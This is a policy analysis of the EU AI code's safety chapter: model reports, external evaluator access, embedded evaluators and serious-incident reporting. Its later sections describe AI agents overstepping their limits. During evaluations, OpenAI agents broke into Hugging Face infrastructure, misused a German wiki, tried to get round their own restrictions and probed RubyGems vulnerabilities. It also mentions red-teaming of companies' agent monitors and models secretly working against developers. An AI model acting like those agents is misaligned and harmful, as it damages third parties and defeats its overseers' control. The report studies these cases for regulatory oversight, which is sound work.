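The duty to assess risks covers a model's whole life cycle, but the Model Report is due only at release. If the company in the calendar finished training in September 2026 and let the model write code for its researchers until March, the AI Office would receive no report on the model during those months. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the AI Act's rules cover the whole life cycle, according to Arab 48, but this is not true of the Model Report.

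The AI Office would learn something indirectly, from the company's notification and Framework. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop, supervise or test other models, but it arrives after that use. If the company never releases the model, the AI Office may see it mentioned only as a tool in another model's report.

It is harder to tell whether a company owes a report when it limits a release. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners to reduce misuse and give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. Supplying such a model commercially to even one partner in the EU probably places it on the market, which means the company owes a report. The company probably owes no report if all the partners are outside the EU, even though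 outsiders are using the model.

Paragraph VII of the Seoul text covers all of these situations. A company that read its commitment broadly would tell its home government about a powerful internal model, but the words "as appropriate" also allow the company not to disclose it.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. These teams could see how a company uses its models months before any report was due. Martino Lena considers access necessary but not enough, because inspectors would still depend on the companies' own definitions of a safe model or a good test. Even so, inspectors could ask about any model they knew existed, which would be an improvement for models used only inside the company.

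### From home governments to the AI Office

Under the Seoul text, companies promise to inform their home governments, while the chapter requires them all to inform a single EU recipient, wherever they are headquartered. This gives the EU written information on American models that it could not have demanded under the Seoul commitments. The chapter does not require companies to tell their home governments anything, so only the vague Seoul promise covers disclosure to them.

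The US government also has a voluntary accord with several AI companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones agreed in December 2026. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones involves reporting to the government on a particular model. US officials may get such information in other ways, but the AI Office could end up with more complete information about an American model than they have.

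A company could send its home government the same Model Report it prepares under the EU code. This would go beyond paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments and take little extra work. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that Europe should make its reporting requirements clear enough for regulators elsewhere to use the results, since companies would rather produce one set of documents than several.

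Companies may worry about sending so much to a foreign regulator, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential material. This protection is also why the chapter can ask for unredacted documents, so a company can't remove a passage just because it would be commercially awkward.

A company may redact a Model Report only if the national security laws that apply to it require this, not merely because its government would prefer it. A foreign government could still use its laws to limit what the EU reads. The redactions would probably affect tests related to nuclear or biological weapons, where governments keep the most secrets and the AI Office most needs good evidence. The chapter has no such exception for the Framework, perhaps because a general description of processes is less likely to contain secrets.

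### Has anyone sent a good report?

As of early December 2026, no Model Report submitted to the AI Office seems to be public. The AI Office also doesn't appear to have published how many it has received or its assessment of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reports make serious arguments or just repeat the chapter's wording.

Christoph expected companies to begin preparing the first reports in spring 2026, although the duties for new models had applied since August 2025. This was only a prediction, but it suggests that the system produced little in its first months. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI publicly outlined how its safety work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but a public account of compliance does not replace the report that the regulator receives.

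According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first information requests required companies whose models pose systemic risk to answer extra questions on Article 55. A complete Model Report would already have covered much of the information requested on security and outside evaluation. The AI Office may have asked anyway because it found the reports too thin, but it may also have wanted to check them or to question companies that had not signed the code.

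Reading the reports properly will take a lot of work. If nine companies each had two models among their most capable and renewed each model's report every six months, the AI Office would receive 36 full reports a year, or about one every ten days, plus updates after incidents or new features. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts, whose recommendations Virkkunen said it was using. The panel can help with difficult questions, but regular staff would still have to compare each report with the last one to find what the company had changed.

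## Must outsiders test the model?

The EU code usually requires independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk before a company releases it in the EU. A company can skip this only if the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or if the company looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised much less, and they could keep most of those promises without giving any outsider access to their models.

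### What the Seoul companies promised

The Seoul commitments, as published on the UK government's website, mention outside testing in three places. Under paragraph I, companies should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate" when they assess a model. This doesn't oblige them to arrange external evaluations.

The list of best practices goes further, with the companies affirming "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported this as a promise to implement current practice. But the list doesn't specify who should attack the model, when, or for how long, so a company could claim to have done it after two academics tested the model for an afternoon.

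Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments only requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company can comply by publishing a statement that no outsiders do.

### The EU rule before release

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's final text requires companies to use outside testers in addition to running their own tests. This duty applies whenever a company carries out the full risk assessment. It applies to each systemic risk separately, so outside testing for biological risks doesn't meet the requirement for cyber-attacks.

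An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom. The chapter sets no threshold for financial dependence, though a tester that earned 60% of its income from the company would struggle to meet the definition and one that earned 2% would probably meet it.

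Evaluators must also have expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and suitable protection for the information they hold. If they need to see commercial secrets, they must agree to keep them confidential.

In return, the company must give them adequate:

- **access to the model**, including, as appropriate, its chain of thought, its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it works), its gradients (which show how changes to the model would affect its output), its logits (raw scores for each possible next word) and the version with the fewest safeguards;
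- **information**, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- **time** to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most risks and methods;
- **computing power, staff and engineering help**, so that they can run long tests, repeat them, and notice when a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score.

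The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their prompts or the model's responses. Otherwise it could learn what a test measures and train its next model to pass it.

The company that plans a release on Monday 1 March 2027 would have to start 20 business days of testing by 1 February. If it first wanted to advertise for evaluators for 20 business days, it would have to publish the advertisement by 4 January, which would leave no time to compare applicants or negotiate a contract. In practice it would need to start looking in the autumn, when the model might not be finished.

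The drafters narrowed this duty late in the process. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had a separate commitment under which independent external assessors would assess systemic risk as well as test the model. The final text requires outsiders only for model evaluations. For example, an outsider who measures how well a model breaks into networks doesn't have to judge whether the company was right to call that risk acceptable.

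### When an older model makes outside tests unnecessary

A company doesn't need outside testers for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To establish that a model qualifies, the company itself compares it with a safe reference model, one risk at a time.

A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
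2. The company knows enough about it. The chapter presumes this for the company's own models. For a rival's model, it presumes it only if the company has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The company must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference between the two models, such as a new tool or a weaker filter, that could make the new one materially more dangerous. The company must allow a wide enough safety margin for what it doesn't know.

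Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a biology benchmark and 45% on a cyber benchmark, and a new, cheaper model scores 52% and 49%. The company can probably skip outside tests for biological risk, but it can't skip them for cyber risk unless it shows that the extra four points make no material difference.

A model from before July 2025 can be a reference even though nobody had to assess it under the chapter. This is probably because no model could have completed the new process on the day the chapter came out, so without this rule even a small update to an old model would have needed the full set of tests. People had also used these models for months or years, which gives some evidence about their risks, though weaker evidence than a proper assessment. The concession mainly helps small models and minor updates, and it matters less each year because a new flagship model will almost always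 outscore anything from early 2025.

A bigger worry is that small gains could add up. If each exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, a company could, for example, make five gains of two points each, ten in total, without an outsider ever testing the result. The chapter seems to prevent this, because a new reference model must have completed the full process, and the chapter describes exempt models as having skipped parts of it. But it doesn't explicitly say that exempt models can't serve as references, so the AI Office would do well to confirm this.

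If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the company has six months to find another reference or do everything it had skipped. The exempt model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime, but the company still can't go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

### When a company finds no evaluator

The other exemption covers a company that searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still failed to appoint a qualified one. This could easily happen, because a radiological or nuclear test may need people with access to state secrets, and few organisations have much experience testing models for mass manipulation.

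The company must then count the missing outside tests as a possible source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. For example, a model might score 30% on cyber tasks, with a risk tier at 40% and a safety margin of eight points, giving an adjusted score of 38%. If the company adds three points because no outsider checked its work, the model reaches the tier at 41%, but if it adds only one, the model stays below. The chapter doesn't specify how much to add, so a company that wants to release the model has a reason to choose the lower figure.

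A company could also abuse the exemption by offering three days of access under a contract no serious evaluator would sign, then reporting that it had failed to appoint anyone. The AI Office could reply that the company hadn't really searched, because it never offered the access and time the chapter requires. To make that argument, the Office would need to see the terms of the offer.

### Testing after release

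Outside testing continues once a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, a company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version it sells, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chain of thought of both where available. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement too. The company must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, so in principle a university group unknown to the company can apply.

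Access to a version with few safeguards lets researchers measure what the model can do separately from how well its filters work. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, researchers can't tell from the refusal whether it could explain it.

The company may not take legal or technical action against evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, in retaliation for testing the model or publishing what they find. This protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone, and if they follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

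That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This improves on the Seoul text, in which companies promised to reward outsiders who find and report flaws but didn't promise to let them publish.

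The 30-day limit and the ban on retaliation appear only in the measure on testing after release. Appendix 3.5 doesn't repeat them for evaluators who test a model before release. These evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report where confidentiality duties allow. Under the chapter, the evaluators should keep control over publication, but there is no deadline by which a company must let them publish.

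### Do evaluators get enough access?

Evaluators' main complaint is about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. It also finds that outside testers often can only send the model questions and read the answers, that they get little information they can verify, and that they have days rather than weeks. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. That is at most about a quarter of the time in the chapter's example.

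Short tests can miss rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With access to the model's raw scores, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the three standards in the chapter's definition of "appropriate":

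| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, with minimal information | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internals, with substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative methods |

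The complaint is fair but slightly overstated, because the chapter does list the kinds of access that may be needed and gives a length of time. However, it has no rule for when each kind is due. AL1 also looks too low for most of the tests the chapter requires, because model evaluations must be at least state of the art. The minor updates that AL1 would suit are often exempt from outside testing.

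Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access to their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from its raw scores, or pass on knowledge of one company's methods while working for another. Someone could also misuse a version without safeguards to plan a cyber-attack. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and long tests can interfere with a release date.

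Evaluators can also be targets of attacks. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Other industries deal with similar problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without copying its weights. The chapter also makes information security part of an evaluator's qualification. These precautions won't eliminate the risk of leaks, but they make it hard to argue that a company can't safely offer more than a few days of questions and answers.

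In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The first three overlap with the chapter's four named risks, but Amodei left out the fourth, manipulation. The chapter mentions automated AI research only as a possible source of risk. Amodei also wanted a government agency to be able to block a model, as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft.

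### What outsiders examined in 2025 and 2026

CSET judged that the chapter as a whole went far beyond industry practice. The leading laboratories already invited outsiders to test their models, so the chapter's main additions to their outside testing were more time and access for the testers.

METR's list of its own work shows how varied outside assessment was. It published summaries of pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also reviewed documents that companies had written about their own models, including Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. According to METR's review, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

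A review of this kind can find a flaw in an argument that a test score would not reveal. But it isn't a model evaluation, so it wouldn't satisfy Appendix 3.5 by itself. It can also come late, as when METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

Outsiders also tested the companies' internal defences. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The chapter requires companies to test how well their safeguards work, but having outsiders examine how a company supervises its own agents goes beyond a standard test of a model about to go on sale.

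METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer uses it. The code's main testing duty has this limitation, because a company can run its lighter evaluations during development without outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes teams with ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI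 Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic began giving METR researchers access in October, starting with six. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR decides what to publish. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

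METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic gives other evaluators less, and those at the lowest of its three access levels, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. On those terms, they probably couldn't count as the evaluators that Measure 3.5 requires after release, because under that measure a company can't normally block evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

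OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to Zvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can elicit this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

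| | EU code, before release | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The model, for each systemic risk | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| When | During the full risk assessment | Continuously | During a four-month pilot |
| Who controls publication | The evaluator, within its confidentiality duties | METR, apart from narrow categories | Apollo, but OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
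| Basis | A code linked to the AI Act | Voluntary promise | Voluntary promise |

The pledges add most during training and internal use, when the code requires no outside tests. They also let outsiders check whether a company follows its own rules. Appendix 3.5 doesn't require such checks, and the Seoul companies promised only to explain any they have. But the pledges don't replace the code's tests, because a team that studies whether models deceive their developers may have nobody who can judge a biological weapons test.

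Researchers who use the company's laptops and desks probably still count as independent under the code, because the chapter accepts on-site access as a way to test a model. Whether the company controls their conclusions matters more than whether it provides their equipment.

Zvi argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged. It gives evaluators the resources each project needs, which is less than the general access an employee has. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The pilot may still become what he described.

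Even METR's broader access has limits. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted" from its report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers therefore couldn't check some of the evidence behind METR's judgement.

Six people are also very few for a company of this size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He still preferred six evaluators to none. His objection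 is a good reason not to treat METR's silence on a topic as evidence that there are no problems.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to outside evaluators.

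Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but the company signed the new agreement with METR about five weeks later. Measure 3.5 of the code, which bans retaliation, wouldn't have helped him because it protects only evaluators, not the employees who work with them.

Amodei has since listed embedded evaluators among the principles he wants in American legislation, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. For now, either company can decline to renew its agreement when it runs out, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code would require it to let the evaluators back in.

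## What must be reported when something goes wrong?

A company that signed the EU code must tell the AI Office about a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Seoul companies made no such promise. The deadlines are clear, but it is much harder to tell which events count as serious incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked or misused several outside websites in 2026, and by mid-September the company had apparently formally reported only one of these episodes.

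### No such duty in the Seoul text

Commitment 9 of the EU code adds a duty to report accidents that is not in the Seoul text. The closest Seoul provision is a promise, in the list of best practices, to "work toward information sharing". Neither that promise nor paragraph VII, on sharing details with trusted actors, mentions accidents.

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, when the code came out. The American companies that signed both documents had no comparable duty in the United States.

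The duty to report comes from the AI Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline in days, but Commitment 9 of the code does. A company that refused to sign the code, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents if it has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but it has no fixed deadline.

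### From first suspicion to final report

A company can report only the incidents it notices, so Measure 9.1 of the European Commission's text requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and firms that build on the model, about any channels for reporting an incident directly. The consultant Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the chapter's suggested methods for watching a model after release include monitoring software repositories and public forums. OpenAI's agents used a software repository and a public forum in the 2026 episodes.

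Once a company has found a serious incident, it must document and report at least nine things, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. what harm it did, and to whom;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model played a part;
5. what material shows the model's part in it;
6. what the company has done or will do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
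8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed;
9. any patterns from its monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only the first seven items on the list, because a root cause can take weeks to find and the AI Office may need to act before then. If the company doesn't yet know something on the list, it says so in the report. It can't delay the report because its investigation is unfinished.

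The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack, theft of model weights, or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

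A company has twice as long to report a death as a hack, probably because a hack can still be spreading while the company investigates, and because it may take longer to establish that a chatbot contributed to somebody's death.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. The duty to report also applies if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The chapter allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. These deadlines are in days, while those for the Framework and the Model Report are in business days, so weekends presumably count here.

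Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report with all nine items within 60 days after that. Measure 9.3 doesn't define "resolved", so a company that had closed a security hole but was still looking for stolen data could argue that the incident was resolved or that it wasn't. The company must keep its records for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later.

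The drafters also tried to ease companies' legal worries about reporting. In the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal, the Commission repeated this when it published its reporting template. This doesn't prevent the AI Office from using the facts in a report against the company, so a cautious lawyer may still advise against reporting when the rules are unclear.

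### What counts as a serious incident?

The AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
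- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list does not include cybersecurity breaches, which appear only in the code. The difference matters because the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading of the same term.

Imagine that an agent (a model that can use tools and act by itself) breaks into a company's server, reads some test files and leaves. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. On a strict reading, this isn't a serious incident under the Act, so it doesn't have to be reported. The five-day deadline would then apply only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. On a wider reading, signatories agreed to report every serious breach, whether or not it caused further harm.

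The strict reading fits the glossary better, but the wider one fits the chapter's instruction to interpret everything in light of its aim, and it explains why the drafters listed breaches separately from the other harms. The two readings often lead to the same result, because an agent that reads customers' personal data may infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU, and an agent that deletes a database may seriously harm property. The readings differ for break-ins that do little damage, and several of the 2026 episodes may have been such break-ins.

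The Act's definition also refers to an AI "system", although Article 55 applies to providers of models. This is probably a smaller problem than it looks, because an agent with tools is a system in any ordinary sense, and the code's test is whether the company's model had a direct or indirect part in the harm.

A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 concerns Article 73, the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The guidance therefore doesn't settle these questions for model providers. DLA Piper noted that many terms in the definition were vague or undefined, and that companies had complained about this.

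### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Suppose an agent tries to break into a hospital's network and fails because the hospital happened to install a security update that morning. The model was as dangerous as if it had succeeded, but the company has no deadline for reporting the attempt to anyone.

The AI Act doesn't mention near misses, as Hennis observes, but the chapter does in four measures. A signatory must consider them when it identifies a model's risks. A near miss can be a reason to review the Framework or update the Model Report. If a serious incident follows, data on related near misses belongs in the final report.

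A company therefore has to keep track of near misses, but the AI Office may learn of them months later or never. One argument for this arrangement is that if companies had to report every failed attempt within five days, the AI Office could receive far more reports than it could read, and companies might stop looking for failed attempts. A short summary every few months would avoid most of these problems, but the chapter doesn't require one.

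### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

The most serious known incident of 2026 began with an attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), AI agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend and compromised part of the platform's production infrastructure. At first, Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible.

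Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena treat the episode as evidence that companies should have stricter duties to share information.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, according to its technical report of August 2026. Under the code, a likely connection between a model and an incident is enough to start the five-day reporting period.

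| Date in 2026 | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the breach public |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 25 July | Last day for the first report to the AI Office |
| 22 August | First update due, if the first report arrived on 25 July and the incident was still unresolved |

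OpenAI seems to have told the Commission in time. On 31 July, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI would therefore have informed them by 21 July, one day after the discovery.

But telling an official differs from filing a report with seven items. The same officials expected more information from both companies and were still considering a more formal follow-up. OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but neither OpenAI nor the AI Office seems to have published the filing date. Outsiders can therefore tell that OpenAI warned the Commission quickly, but not whether the formal report arrived by 25 July.

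The deadline also depends on when a company becomes aware of the incident. If OpenAI had needed another month to recognise its own agents, the deadline would have been a month later. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one with good monitoring, although it may be breaching its duty under Measure 9.1 to look for incidents.

### Did OpenAI have to report it at all?

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Writing for Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the rules do cover the breach, but warn that companies may not have to report future incidents.

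The exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world, as the news service MLex (2026) pointed out, but it is unclear what this means for a model that escapes from a closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. OpenAI hadn't planned a test on Hugging Face's servers, so an escape like that one doesn't fit the definition well.

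A better argument for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already a released product available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses. The exemption is therefore hard to apply to it, even during an internal test.

Under the code, a model's indirect involvement in an incident can be enough to require a report, and GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been more than indirectly involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI therefore probably had to report the breach, provided that it was serious enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but the duty to report doesn't depend on which model did most of the damage.

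This argument would fail if every model in an incident were unreleased. OpenAI is a provider because of the models it sells, and it is debatable whether that makes it responsible under Article 55 for a model it has never sold. A company could run its next attack test with only an internal model, lose control of that model in the same way, and reasonably argue that it had no duty to report the incident to the AI Office.

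The Commission rejects that argument. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. In October its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

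Four members of the European Parliament disagreed, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. They argued that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when something goes on the market, and that experts haven't agreed on how it applies before then.

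The Commission's view better fits a law meant to prevent a loss of control, since a model can escape as easily before its release as afterwards. The lawmakers' view is closer to the wording of the exemption. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means, but a case could take years to reach it. Signatories have a further reason to follow the Commission, because Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

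### The German wiki

Before OpenAI's agents misused Hugging Face in 2026, they had misused another outside site. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some agents also tried to get round their own restrictions and to exploit security flaws in the site.

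Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that OpenAI officials knew about this and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI then told the AI Office about the wiki. On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and Hennis took this to be about the wiki. But in the words ABC Color quotes, Regnier didn't specify which incident the report covered, and he declined to say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Euractiv's account is later and distinguishes between the two incidents, so Regnier was probably referring to the Hugging Face report.

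Hennis argues that the wiki didn't meet the Act's definition anyway. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a neglected website with agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. This argument holds even though he seems to have been wrong about the filing. The attempts to exploit flaws in the site make the case less clear under the code. If one had succeeded, OpenAI might have had a cybersecurity breach to report, and if they all failed, they look like near misses.

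### RubyGems

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents also used RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download code. Independent researchers published an account of this on 11 September. According to Euractiv, they found that the agents had targeted the registry and tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claims about vulnerabilities.

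A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report. Soares says the AI Act required one. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv's more careful account is better supported, because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what the agents did.

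| Episode | One of the Act's four harms? | Serious cybersecurity breach? | Formal report by mid-September 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Possibly, depending on the damage and data affected | Yes | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably not | Doubtful | Apparently not |
| RubyGems | No clear evidence | Disputed | No |

The code's rule on suspicion doesn't solve the problem with RubyGems, because it covers a company that suspects its model caused a breach but doesn't clearly cover one that knows its model was there and isn't sure a breach took place. OpenAI benefits from a narrow reading of the rule, and it was also best placed to know the facts because it had the agents' logs, which the researchers and the AI Office presumably did not have.

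Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it reported only the worst case. That pattern is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that only the Hugging Face break-in met the definition. The Commission hasn't publicly found that OpenAI broke the law in any of these cases.

### Incidents that companies find late

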